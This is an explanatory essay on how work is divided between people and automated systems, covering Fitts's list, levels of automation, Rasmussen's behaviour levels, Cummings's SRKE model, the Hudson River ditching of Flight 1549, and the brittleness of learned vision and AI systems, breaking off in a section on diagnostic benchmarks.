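# Human-machine teaming under uncertainty: where people outperform automated systems in perceiving, deciding and acting

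## What is the loop of perception, cognition and action?

Human-machine teaming is the design and study of work that people and machines do together towards a shared goal. Airline pilots using autopilots, drone operators and nuclear plant staff all work this way. In every such system, someone has to decide which parts of the job people should keep and which the machine should do. Engineers call this function allocation.

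How to divide work between people and machines is an old question that remains open. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, noted that NASA had faced it in planning the Apollo missions and that engineers had made little progress since. She wrote that most engineers prefer to automate as much as possible, and that many control engineers regard the person as "a mere disturbance in the system". Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, searched the literature from 2000 to 2024 and found the field fragmented. They identified 149 relevant papers and selected 17 for close analysis.

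A designer might keep a person in the system because an expert handles uncertain situations better than the machine does, because the person can serve as a backup when the machine fails, or because the two together may outperform either alone. These are separate claims, since someone can be excellent at handling uncertain situations and still be a poor backup.

Cummings approaches the question by asking what any agent, human or machine, has to do in order to act at all.

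### The loop in a cockpit and in a car

*Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (Cummings, Roff and colleagues, 2018) describes human intelligence as a loop of perception, cognition and action. A person senses something, works out what to do about it, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the loop starts again when the person senses the change.

A pilot assigned to fly at 10,000 feet sees that the altimeter reads 9,900. Reading the altimeter is perception. Comparing the reading with the assigned altitude is cognition, and it yields a difference of 100 feet, which control engineers call an error signal. The pilot then raises the nose slightly, which is action. As the aircraft climbs, the error shrinks, and the pilot lowers the nose again before the aircraft overshoots.

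That last correction depends on more than the altitude itself. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report by ten psychologists for American aviation planners, compares the pilot to an "error-reducing servo", a device that keeps adjusting its output until it reaches a set value. The pilot responds to the aircraft's position, how fast that position is changing, and its acceleration, and must also compensate for a human time lag. The report cites flight experiments from 1947 in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then showed them either the instrument panel or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin a correction when using the instruments and 1.35 seconds when looking at the ground.

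An autonomous car runs the same loop with different parts. Its sensors include cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software combines their signals into a world model, an internal picture of the car's surroundings. The model has to include every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, along with an estimate of where each will be in the next few seconds. The software uses the model to compute where paths might cross, then compares the car's options and selects one. The car steers or brakes, and the sensors register the result.

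There is too much to compute exactly in the time available, so the software works with probabilities. For example, a cyclist approaching a parked van may swing out into the lane or stop, and the car has to slow down or hold its speed before either happens. Cummings and colleagues point out that human drivers make this kind of estimate constantly and with little effort, while a computer needs considerable processing power for it. A drone's task is simpler because its world model can consist of maps showing preferred routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, with radar to indicate which altitudes are clear and GPS coordinates to define the route.

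According to Cummings, an autonomous system's performance depends above all on how accurate its world model is and how promptly new sensor data update it. This is because every step after perception relies on the model and has no separate information about the road, so a planning algorithm can select the best possible path through an inaccurate model.

The first fatal crash of a car in self-driving mode shows what an inaccurate model does. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove at full speed into the side of a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the investigators' findings as Cummings and colleagues report them, sunlight reflecting off the white trailer confused the sensors, and the system could not distinguish the trailer from the sky. It neither braked nor gave a warning. Better braking software would have made no difference, since the model contained nothing to brake for. (The investigators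 nonetheless placed ultimate responsibility on the driver, for failing to oversee the car.)

An outdated world model does similar damage. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second. If its world model is half a second old, the car is about 14 metres further down the road than the model indicates, and a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb is still on the pavement in the model.

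### Automated and autonomous systems

Two machines can run this loop but reach their outputs in very different ways. Cummings calls a system automated if it follows fixed if-then rules. Such a system is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output unless a component fails. She calls a system autonomous if it reasons probabilistically, estimating the best course of action from its sensor data. The same input may then produce a range of behaviours.

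This meaning of "autonomous" differs from the everyday one, which is roughly "without a person". Some military drones can take off, photograph a target and fly home, but in 2018 Cummings classed them as automated because they did not reason as they went. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, can land itself if it loses communication with its operators, but it also does this by following a stored rule.

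The distinction between automated and autonomous systems matters for testing. Engineers can test an automated system on a given case once and expect the same result next time, provided nothing breaks. If an autonomous system succeeds once, they know only that it can succeed in that case. Real machines often combine the two. A driverless car may estimate the probability that the shape ahead is an obstacle, then apply a fixed braking procedure once the estimate is high enough. The car's behavior is not perfectly predictable even though the procedure is fixed, because braking depends on the estimate.

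### Lists and levels

The earliest well-known answer to the allocation question predates all of this technology. The 1951 report, written by psychologists, was meant to help planners decide which air traffic jobs should go to pilots and controllers and which to equipment. It listed six abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day and five in which machines appeared to surpass people. Four of the contrasts are listed below, matched by topic.

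| | People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning | Induction: forming general principles from particular cases | Deduction, including calculation |
| Procedure | Improvising and adapting | Repeating routine tasks |
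| Senses and force | Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |

According to the report, the human eye can see a black wire a sixteenth of an inch thick against a clear sky from a quarter of a mile away. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that later writers nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

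Fitts hedged the comparison more carefully than many of its later users, conceding that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Some six decades later, the engineer Thomas Sheridan, a central figure in this field, judged the list "well out of date" in *Automation as alien*, observing that sensors and computers had clearly overtaken people on many of the items where the list had favored people. Any fixed list of human strengths is likely to become outdated in this way, because machines keep gaining abilities.

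The report also made a recommendation that has held up better. It described people as poor at monitoring machines and proposed that machines should generally monitor people instead. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace.

A list of strengths assigns each function to either the person or the machine. The next influential scheme allowed for degrees. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance, introduced a scale of ten levels of automation. For example, when an aircraft is heading towards a storm, the pilot at level 1 works out a detour with no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one route, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the pilot approves. At level 6 it flies the detour unless the pilot vetoes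 it within a limited time. At level 7 it changes course first and informs the pilot afterwards. At level 10 it acts by itself and ignores the pilot. The scale chiefly measures authority, meaning who has the final decision.

A single number is too coarse to describe most real systems, however. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. According to Cummings, it refined the ten levels by applying them separately to perception, cognition and action. In the storm example, radar might find and track the storm with no human help, a computer might propose a detour at level 4, and the pilot might then fly it by hand. The aircraft then has a different level of automation at each stage of the loop, and these levels can change from one phase of the flight to the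 next.

### The substitution objection

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected lists of this kind. They argued that such lists treat people and machines as substitutes, as though a designer could move a function from the human column to the machine column and leave everything else unchanged. But the effects of automation are qualitative. It transforms the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

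Altitude control illustrates their point. An autopilot can take over this task, but the pilot must then set it up, watch what it does, and stay ready to fly by hand. In a talk at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett said that pilots fly manually for only two to seven minutes of an average flight and spend the rest managing. She added that as the technology advances, the tasks left to people become rarer and harder. A comparison of human and machine strengths made before the autopilot was introduced would not have included those tasks.

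*The ironies of human factors* extends the criticism to the field's beginnings, arguing that human engineering aimed partly to make people perform as reliably as the machines they worked with, through training, design and automation. Comparing people with machines on reliability favours the machines.

Cummings accepts much of this, but she replies that the engineers who have to build systems learn to reduce variability, and few have any training in human behaviour. They will look for criteria whether or not psychologists approve of the ones available. She argues that the levels of automation help engineers picture the options and give them a shared language for debating them, and that nobody intended the levels as rigid design rules.

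That is a reasonable defence of the levels as a vocabulary, but a weaker defence of using them to predict what will happen when a particular team uses a particular system. Jamieson and Skraaning note that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex working environments, which leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and observation. Parasuraman and his co-authors had themselves written that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Cummings has found that even the vocabulary can mislead. In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the record of a workshop session on drones, she complained that her engineering students take the levels literally and will design to level five if they are told it exists.

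### Supervisory control and the sources of uncertainty

In manual control, the operator acts on the task directly. In supervisory control, a person directs and monitors a machine that carries out the task, as Pritchett's pilots do for most of a flight. An early laboratory version was a computer-controlled manipulator called SUPERMAN. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan gave the human operator the high-level functions connected with the unpredictable parts of a task and left the well-defined subtasks to the machine. Some driverless cars receive remote assistance, a related but looser arrangement in which a distant person advises the vehicle while it continues to drive itself.

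Supervisory control reduces the operator's mental load, but perhaps least when the operator most needs help. In a small experiment with an army drone, which Cummings described at the workshop, it helped in normal conditions. In a simulated accident it could slow things down, although it did no worse than manual control. One limited experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that the value of a given division of work between human and machine depends on how uncertain the situation is.

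For Cummings, a situation is uncertain when nobody can determine it precisely, often because information is missing or degraded and many variables may be unknown. She also uses uncertainty as the scale for her model of human and machine abilities, which runs from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise.

Some uncertainty comes from the surroundings. Her example is birds near an airport, which on rare occasions are ingested by an engine. The people and machines inside the system also introduce uncertainty. Operators differ from one another, and each varies from hour to hour. Software that reasons probabilistically can behave differently on the same input, and sensors degrade or fail. Because people are also a source of uncertainty, the case for keeping a person in the loop as a remedy for it is more complicated.

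The two kinds of uncertainty can combine. In 2009, ice formed on the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, which began giving the pilots false information. An external condition had caused an instrument fault that affected the perception stage of the pilots' own loop. Cummings attributes the crash that followed to pilot error, saying the pilots lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope with that uncertainty.

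## What does Cummings's model give to people and what to machines?

Cummings's SRKE model is named after its four levels of behaviour: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. The higher the level, the more of the work she leaves to people. The first three levels come from Jens Rasmussen, who developed them to describe human behaviour, whether or not a machine could do the same job.

### Rasmussen's three levels

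Rasmussen worked at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), his earlier work included designing the control room of a Danish nuclear reactor and studying how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits. In 1983 he pointed out that even highly automated plants depended on their staff, partly to cope with unforeseen situations. To predict how people would act in them, he distinguished three kinds of behaviour.

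Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised movement, such as riding a bicycle. Once a person decides to act, the movement runs without conscious control, and the person usually cannot explain how they do it. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and follows a stored procedure, which they can usually state. The procedure may come from experience or from someone else's instructions, such as a recipe. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person must then state the goal, think of possible plans and test them, either by trial and error or with a mental model of how the system works.

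Rasmussen illustrated all three with a flowmeter, a gauge that shows how much liquid is passing through a pipe. An operator holding the flow steady watches the needle and corrects each deviation, which is a skill. An operator following a procedure compares the reading with a list. If the reading is off, the operator adjusts the flow when the valve is open and recalibrates the meter when it is closed. If recalibration does not help, the procedure has no further rule to offer. The operator then has to think about how the pipe and valve work, and may suspect a leak.

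The gauge is the same in all three cases, so the level depends on the person, including their training and how much attention they are paying. Rasmussen also stressed that the levels interact and that the boundary between skills and rules is indistinct.

People find it hard to switch from following rules to reasoning from knowledge. Rasmussen's evidence for this came from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted his gauges according to the emergency procedures, which covered only the failures the designers had anticipated. He saw a high reading and wrongly concluded that the system contained too much water. Another said the crew had kept trying to work out which procedure applied, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

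### What Cummings added

In 2014, Cummings added expertise to Rasmussen's levels as a fourth, above knowledge, and drew uncertainty as a vertical axis beside them. Her diagram has a horizontal scale with computers at one end and humans at the other. As uncertainty rises, the advantage shifts from the computer to the human.

The diagram began as a teaching aid. Cummings had spent more than a decade trying to get engineers to consider the human early in design, and she found that this diagram produced the "aha" moment better than anything else she had tried. *Informing Autonomous System Design* (Cummings, 2018) similarly presented it as a way to help people from different technical backgrounds think about function allocation. Later versions kept the same four levels, but *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) replaced the aviation examples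 with driving ones.

The table combines the two sets of examples with her 2014 recommendations on how far to automate each level.

| Level | Aviation example | Driving example | How far to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills: practised, nearly automatic sensing and movement | Holding heading, altitude and airspeed | Keeping between the lane lines | Best candidate, if sensors reliably report the system's state and any error |
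| Rules: recognising a situation and applying a stored procedure | Looking up and following the procedure for an engine warning light | Stopping at a stop sign | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge: planning from a mental model when no stored procedure fits | Choosing between a river and a runway after losing both engines | Working out that a sign half covered by leaves is a stop sign | Partial: machines can organise, filter and combine data |
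| Expertise: judgement gained by using knowledge in widely varying and uncertain conditions | Assessing a new failure quickly after handling many different ones | Deciding what to do when several signs conflict | Human reasoning is superior, with automation as a teammate |

### Skills and rules

Skills are the easiest level to automate because they usually come with a clear feedback loop. A computer can hold an aircraft's altitude with an equation, and Cummings argued that it does so better than a pilot. People struggle to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes, get tired, and take about half a second to react, while an aircraft's computers can correct a deviation within microseconds. Driverless trucks in mines drive so consistently that engineers have to program in some variation. Otherwise the trucks follow exactly the same tracks and wear ruts that make the road difficult for human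 drivers.

The machine's advantage depends on reliable sensors and low uncertainty. An aircraft in normal flight meets both conditions. Its accelerometers, gyroscopes, satellite navigation and engine sensors let the computer determine very precisely whether the flight is stable. Surgical robots in 2014 had no sensors of comparable maturity, so surgeons still guided the instruments by remote control, although much of surgery is practised movement. Cars of the time could park themselves but had great difficulty following the gestures of a police officer directing traffic. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, so the tasks that meet the conditions have changed, but the conditions still apply.

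Cummings's account of skills is simpler than Rasmussen's. She quotes him as saying that movement is a response to an error signal, and adds that control engineers learn exactly this. But Rasmussen's sentence began with "Only occasionally". He thought people rarely worked this way, mainly in slow, precise tasks such as drawing. Movements in handwriting or sport are too fast for the senses to correct as they happen, so people rely on feedforward control, in which they predict what is needed from an internal model and act before any error appears.

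The omission hardly matters for holding altitude, because an error-correcting loop keeps the aircraft level regardless of how a human pilot would do it. It matters more for driving, because if people steer through traffic partly by prediction, a simple feedback loop may not be able to replace them, even when the driving feels effortless.

Rule-based behaviour also suits computers, since they are good at following if-then instructions. When an engine light comes on, a pilot first steadies the aircraft, which is a skill, and then opens the manual, because there are too many procedures to memorise. Choosing the right procedure is often hard, because a single alarm can indicate several faults, and faults can occur together.

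A computer will carry out a procedure more consistently than any person, but it relies on sensor data to pick the correct one. Cummings cited evidence that cars with radar can brake much more effectively than human drivers, though they must first detect the obstacle. Much of nuclear reactor control is automatic because the rules rest on well-understood physics and the sensors represent the state of the plant accurately.

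Cummings saw route planning as a task for people and machines to work on together. An algorithm can find the fastest route from the traffic rules and a map, but it may lack information about a crash or storm that has made the route slow or impassable. She also questioned whether the theoretically optimal route was the right goal. When time is short, a robust route that is good enough may be preferable to an optimal one that takes longer to compute and rests on wrong assumptions.

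### Knowledge and expertise

At the top two levels, the situation is ambiguous and has no mathematically optimal answer. Cummings gives people the main role here, with machines in support, because people can form general rules from particular cases (induction). Her example is Athena, a decision-support system that applies medical guidelines on high blood pressure and opioid treatment. Athena searches and filters information, and doctors guide it from their own experience.

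Repetition can make someone knowledgeable about a task, but in Cummings's view a person becomes an expert only by having to use that knowledge under vastly different conditions. If two pilots have both flown thousands of hours, she considers the one who has dealt with many system failures more expert than the one who has never had a system fail. Flight hours are therefore a poor measure of expertise. By the same reasoning, years spent supervising equipment that almost never fails would add little expertise.

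Cummings describes expert judgement as "fast and frugal", a phrase she takes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues. An expert working this way needs only a few pieces of information to rule out the bad options and settle on a workable one, without listing every possible plan and comparing the likely outcomes. This saves time, which can be scarce in an emergency.

That makes her fourth level an awkward extension of the other three. Rasmussen described knowledge-based reasoning as slow, because people can hold only a few parts of a problem in mind at once and must work through it step by step. Rapid intuition seems closer to his lower levels, where a person recognises a pattern and responds without much analysis. An experienced pilot might recognise a failure that a beginner would have to reason through from first principles. If so, some of what Cummings calls expertise consists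 of rules and skills for problems that once required knowledge-based reasoning.

### Flight 1549 at each level

Cummings's main example of knowledge-based behaviour is US Airways Flight 1549. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 carrying 155 people took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. About two minutes later, at roughly 2,800 feet, it struck a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision. Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured.

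Cummings and colleagues call this the "quintessential" knowledge-based case, because the captain had no rule for choosing between an airport and the river. The accident investigation's findings let us trace the flight through the other levels as well.

The main skill was gliding at the right speed. Sullenberger told investigators he had tried to hold the speed that gives the longest glide, and had kept a safe margin after extending the flaps. The flight data showed the aircraft was slower than he thought for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed pilots would normally select. The investigators attributed this partly to stress and an overwhelming workload. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but alerts about nearby terrain suppress it while they are sounding, and there were 15 of those alerts in the last minute and a half.

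The aircraft's flight computers made up for part of this. In their normal mode, they limit the angle at which the wings meet the air so that the aircraft cannot stall. This let Sullenberger safely pull his control stick all the way back in the last 50 feet to soften the landing. But the computers also weakened his command, and the nose rose less than it could have.

Cummings credits the automation with a larger role than the investigators' findings support. She writes that the A320 responds to a complete engine failure by trimming itself, calculating the ideal gliding speed and adjusting its pitch for landing, and that a single button seals it for contact with water. According to the investigators, the aircraft can calculate the best gliding speed and mark it on the pilots' displays, but the captain had to fly that speed himself, and the crew never reached the ditching part of the checklist.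 The stall protection is still good evidence for her view of skills, because under extreme pressure the computers kept the aircraft within safe limits more dependably than a pilot with nearly 20,000 hours of experience.

At the level of rules, the crew had a checklist for the failure of both engines. Airbus had written the three-page checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where there is time to work through it. One of its first steps called for a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the collision. The first officer then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged for any action to help. The crew completed about a third of the checklist. A computer following the same steps in order would have had the same problems.

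At this level, recent training helped more than long experience. The first officer had flown the A320 for only 37 hours, but he had just finished his course on it. He immediately recognised which checklist applied, and Sullenberger recalled that the first officer already had it out when asked for it.

The choice of where to land was the knowledge-based part. Less than a minute after hitting the birds, Sullenberger told the controller that they might end up in the Hudson. He then asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, and ruled it out roughly half a minute later. He later explained that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he fell short he would have nowhere else to land. Teterboro was too far away for an aircraft so low and slow. The river was the only other place that was long, wide and smooth enough. This is close to what Cummings means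 by fast and frugal judgement, since a few facts were enough to eliminate the alternatives. But Sullenberger's later account may be tidier than his thinking was at the time.

Sullenberger also showed expertise in a smaller decision. About ten seconds after the collision, he started the auxiliary power unit, an extra source of electricity. The checklist put that step much later, at a point the crew never reached. The investigators found that without it, the flight computers would have dropped out of their normal mode and the aircraft would have lost its protection against stalling. By starting the unit early, he preserved that protection, which was the automation's most useful contribution.

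Sullenberger's expertise may not have come from the source Cummings describes. His official record showed no accidents or incidents, although it might not include smaller faults. His airline's training had not prepared him for this emergency either. US Airways practised double engine failures in the simulator at 25,000 feet, and an engine always restarted before the exercise ended. Sullenberger credited training in the fundamentals of keeping control of the aircraft, managing the situation and landing as soon as possible. The flight shows good judgement in a new situation, but one case cannot show whether varied experience, long practice or general training produced it.

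### Testing the captain's choice

The investigators used an Airbus simulator to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. The pilots knew in advance what would happen and turned towards an airport immediately after losing thrust. They landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable runs, five times on one LaGuardia runway, twice on another and once at Teterboro.

Real pilots need time to understand what has gone wrong and decide what to do. To allow for this, the investigators had a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia, and that attempt failed. A single run is weak evidence, but the A320's descent rate supports the result. A gliding A320 descends at about 1,600 feet a minute, so it loses around 900 feet in 35 seconds, and the aircraft had been at only about 2,800 feet. The investigators concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

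These tests can also support an argument for more automation. The 35 seconds represented human thinking time, so a machine that detected at once that the engines would not recover could have turned immediately and might have reached a runway. But the simulator pilots failed in 7 of the 15 runs, and the direct route back to LaGuardia crossed Manhattan. Such a machine would still have needed to weigh roughly even odds of landing against the danger to people on the ground.

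It would also have needed information that the aircraft did not have. The engine controls could detect a problem but could not show the crew that the damage was beyond repair. The investigators recommended developing that ability so that pilots would not waste time on hopeless restarts. A better machine might have helped most by reducing the captain's uncertainty and leaving him to choose where to land.

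Survival is an imperfect measure of his judgement because it also depended on other circumstances. The weather was clear, the first ferry arrived within about three minutes, and the aircraft happened to have rafts for long flights over water, though this route did not require them. The simulator tests are better evidence because they compare landing on the river with the alternatives.

### Weapons and the five design questions

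The division of labour becomes more contentious when the decision is whether to kill someone. Cummings and colleagues compare two missions for an autonomous drone. In the first, the drone has to hit a fixed target on a military base, which they considered achievable because many countries already had missiles that could do it. In the second, it has to find a particular person and establish from live images that firing will kill only that person. In 2018, they judged that no drone could do this.

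The fixed target stays where the planners said it would be, so the first mission is mostly navigation. The second mission involves identifying a person who moves, may look different from earlier photographs, and may be standing next to someone the camera cannot see. It also calls for moral judgement. Cummings and colleagues accept that a human would also be guessing from incomplete information. They show that the task is hard for a machine, but to show that people do it acceptably well, they would also need to know how often human operators make mistakes.

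As the example shows, the diagram has an axis for uncertainty but none for consequences. Cummings and colleagues mention a thermostat that predicts when its owner will come home. Its task might be just as uncertain as the drone's, but a wrong prediction would only leave the house cold. A designer could reasonably automate the thermostat and refuse to automate the weapon solely because the weapon's errors would be more serious. Cummings and colleagues do treat whether a robot should be allowed to take a life as a separate ethical question for designers and policymakers.

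For practical work, Cummings turned the model into five questions for engineers:

1. Can the sensors provide all the necessary data, reliably enough to approximate the skills of a trained person?
2. Is there so much uncertainty in the environment or the sensors that a person needs to supervise?
3. Can people compensate for weaknesses in the machine's sensing or reasoning, and how can they do so without becoming overloaded?
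4. Would the machine reason better with human guidance and coaching?
5. Can the machine help the person reduce uncertainty, especially where the task needs knowledge or expertise, and can the person do the same for the machine?

On Flight 1549, the fifth question would have drawn attention to the missing information about engine damage, and the third to a captain too busy to notice his falling speed. The questions are more useful than the diagram here because they concern particular sensors and people, so an engineer can find the answers.

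The second question, though, is based on an unstated assumption that human supervision is the natural response to uncertainty. Someone who handles uncertainty well may still be a poor backup. Sullenberger was already in the cockpit, monitoring the climb, when he saw the birds, whereas a supervisor who first has to work out what the machine has been doing starts from a worse position.

### Limits of the model

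The uncertainty axis has no units, and the diagram does not mark where rule-based tasks end and knowledge-based ones begin. Even an engineer who knows exactly how a radar performs in heavy rain cannot use it to work out whether a person should take over. Two engineers could place the same task at different points on the axis and have no way to settle the disagreement. Cummings's placement of Flight 1549 is also debatable. She classes the decision as knowledge-based, but it involved great uncertainty, little time and rapid judgement, all of which she associates with expertise.

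Cummings acknowledges that the levels form a continuum without clear thresholds. She calls the allocation of roles "as much art as science" because these systems have too many interacting variables for anyone to derive an exact solution.

Rasmussen's defence of qualitative models applies here. He thought they were useful in their own right, although engineers often regard them as rough drafts to be replaced eventually by quantitative ones. A designer who can predict which kind of behaviour a display will prompt can choose a better display, even without a formula. But Rasmussen also wrote that only tests of a model's limits and errors can validate it, not good performance. Examples chosen to illustrate the four levels do not meet that standard, because they could not have shown the model to be wrong.

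Another difficulty is that Cummings uses Rasmussen's levels to classify tasks, although they describe how a person is behaving. Keeping a car in its lane is a skill for most drivers but takes conscious effort for a learner, so the advice to "automate the skills" is incomplete unless the designer specifies whose skills. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *Ecological Interface Design*, stayed closer to the original idea by using the three levels to design displays for people who would keep doing the work. In their approach, a good display supports all three kinds of behaviour without forcing the operator to reason at a higher level than the task demands.

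Uncertainty and unfamiliarity are also different, although the diagram shows them rising together. The next spin of a roulette wheel is highly uncertain, but expertise doesn't help to predict it. A new kind of mathematical problem may have no missing information, yet no stored procedure will solve it. That problem requires what Rasmussen calls knowledge-based reasoning but involves little uncertainty in Cummings's sense, so the diagram gives no clear guidance on whether a person or a machine should attempt it.

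The most serious objection is circularity. If "expertise" just means whatever machines cannot yet do, then people are better at it by definition, and a designer learns nothing from the model.

Cummings's treatment of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, shows how this could happen. Many people took Watson as proof that a computer could reason from knowledge. Cummings replied that it was searching large databases and matching patterns, and that its task involved little uncertainty. She may well have been right, but the same reply is available every time a machine succeeds at something difficult. She predicted at the 2018 National Academies workshop that people would continue to be pushed up the scale as robots took over the lower end, but people will always be at the top if a task moves down the scale whenever a machine masters it.

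Her half-hidden stop sign raises the same problem. Engineers usually respond to such failures by training the software on more pictures of obscured signs, but Cummings doubts that they can ever collect enough to cover every condition. If they did succeed with stop signs, one could say either that the car now shows knowledge-based behaviour or that reading the sign only ever required skills and rules. The model has no criterion for choosing between these descriptions, which have opposite implications for what machines can do.

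Cummings's claims have also become firmer. In 2014 she wrote that knowledge-based reasoning and true expertise were beyond computers "for now". By 2021 she was arguing that no form of AI could reproduce top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in missing information. She concluded that AI should not run safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. The 2021 claim about reasoning is more useful than the earlier one because a single clear counterexample would refute it.

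Researchers can avoid the circularity because Cummings's definitions of uncertainty and expertise do not refer to machines. Before any machine attempts a set of tasks, researchers could rate each task by how much information is missing and how far it differs from earlier cases, then compare people and machines on those tasks. The model predicts that machine performance will fall faster than expert performance as the ratings rise. This prediction could prove false, and researchers would have to test it again as machines improved.

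## Do machines still fail in unfamiliar situations?

Cummings's model predicts that machines perform worse relative to experts as a situation becomes more uncertain. In her view, this is because learned systems, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule, perceive the world in a brittle way, meaning that they fail outside the narrow conditions they were built or trained for. For example, speech software may understand a New Yorker but not a person from Appalachia saying the same sentence. This kind of failure is only annoying in a telephone menu but can be fatal in a car's vision system.

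She developed this argument between 2014 and 2021. Machines have improved enormously since then, though more in some abilities than in others.

### Reasoning from the senses and from expectation

Cummings explains brittleness using a distinction from cognitive science. People combine bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from what they sense, with top-down reasoning, which uses what they expect to fill in what their senses missed.

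In her account, learned vision systems have only the first. A typical system detects edges, where light meets dark in an image, and joins them into line segments. Training on tens of thousands of pictures of tigers produces a set of mathematical relationships between segments that usually go with the label "tiger". Once the software has assigned the label, a car can apply a rule such as stopping for animals.

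Suppose snow covers part of a lane marking. The camera picks up broken edges that no longer match the system's pattern for a lane line. A driver sees the same broken line but expects it to continue, and infers where it runs beneath the snow. Drivers recognise the half-covered stop sign in Cummings's example the same way. Cummings stresses that people do this almost instantly and with little or no experience of the particular scene.

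Her third example, the Kanizsa triangle, is a drawing of three discs, each with a wedge missing, and three V shapes. Most people see two overlapping triangles, although the drawing contains no complete triangle. Cummings wrote in 2021 that a vision algorithm would detect only the discs and the Vs, and that machine learning had so far failed to recognise or create visual illusions.

Top-down reasoning helps only when the expectation behind it is right. One of the triangles people see in the drawing has no outline, so the expectation that lets them fill in a hidden lane line can also make them see something that is not there. The operators at Three Mile Island made a more serious mistake of this kind when they interpreted their gauges using procedures that did not fit the accident.

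### Why more training data might not help

Cummings compares the usual remedy, retraining the software on more pictures of obscured signs, to plugging leaks in a dyke with a finger. A new model of lidar needs new training data, and more data each time it is used in unfamiliar conditions. Each round of retraining takes a lot of labour and fixes only one problem.

Gaps in training data multiply quickly. In a hypothetical example, twenty types of sign, ten kinds of weather and ten ways of blocking the view make 2,000 combinations. At 10,000 pictures for each, engineers would need 20 million pictures, and they might have to start again when they change the camera.

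But this calculation holds only if the software has to learn every combination separately. If training on leaves in front of stop signs also helps with leaves in front of speed limit signs, the engineers need far fewer pictures. They have to find out by experiment how much learning carries over, and the answer can change from one generation of software to the next.

Cummings's second reason for doubt is that deep learning, in her view, detects patterns but cannot reason about cause and effect, which people do when they decide how to act in a situation without precedent. If she is right, more examples would improve the pattern detection but would not add causal reasoning.

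### The older evidence

Much of the evidence she offered is now of historical interest. In 2014 she cited a neural network that she said recognised cats with 15.8% accuracy. A later version of the argument correctly gives that figure as the network's accuracy across some 22,000 categories of object. Random guessing among that many categories would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. The network did about 3,500 times better, so its result was a sign of rapid progress as much as of weakness.

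Cummings also discussed Watson, which IBM extended from quiz questions to medicine, including cancer diagnosis. In 2021 she cited reporting that called the effort a costly and potentially deadly failure. That was fair evidence about Watson, but it is little evidence of what later systems can do with a medical case.

She also described experiments designed to fool vision software. One group put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an algorithm read it as a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Another group found that changing a single pixel could produce a wrong label. These results showed that the software relied on features that people ignore. But the researchers had searched for the changes most likely to cause errors, so the experiments could not show how often ordinary dirt or shadow would do the same. A more natural example was a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident,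 which software trained on upright motorcycles might not recognise.

### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics severely test the claim that machines cannot reason without precedent, because nobody has a procedure for solving them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI reliability, opens with recent results of this kind. In September 2026, OpenAI announced formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Alpöge posted a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, together with a proof of its generalised form.

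This is the kind of knowledge-based work that Cummings had placed beyond computers "for now" in 2014, and for mathematics that period has ended.

Mathematics, though, involves little uncertainty in her sense. A proof checker can also reject faulty steps, so a system can fail 99 times and still prove the theorem on the hundredth attempt. A car can't discard its errors this way, and missing one stop sign in a hundred may kill someone.

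### Diagnosis with facts missing

Medical diagnosis is closer to the situations Cummings has in mind, because a doctor seeing a new patient lacks most of the relevant facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this, SDBench, which turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI system must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case record and releases information only on request.

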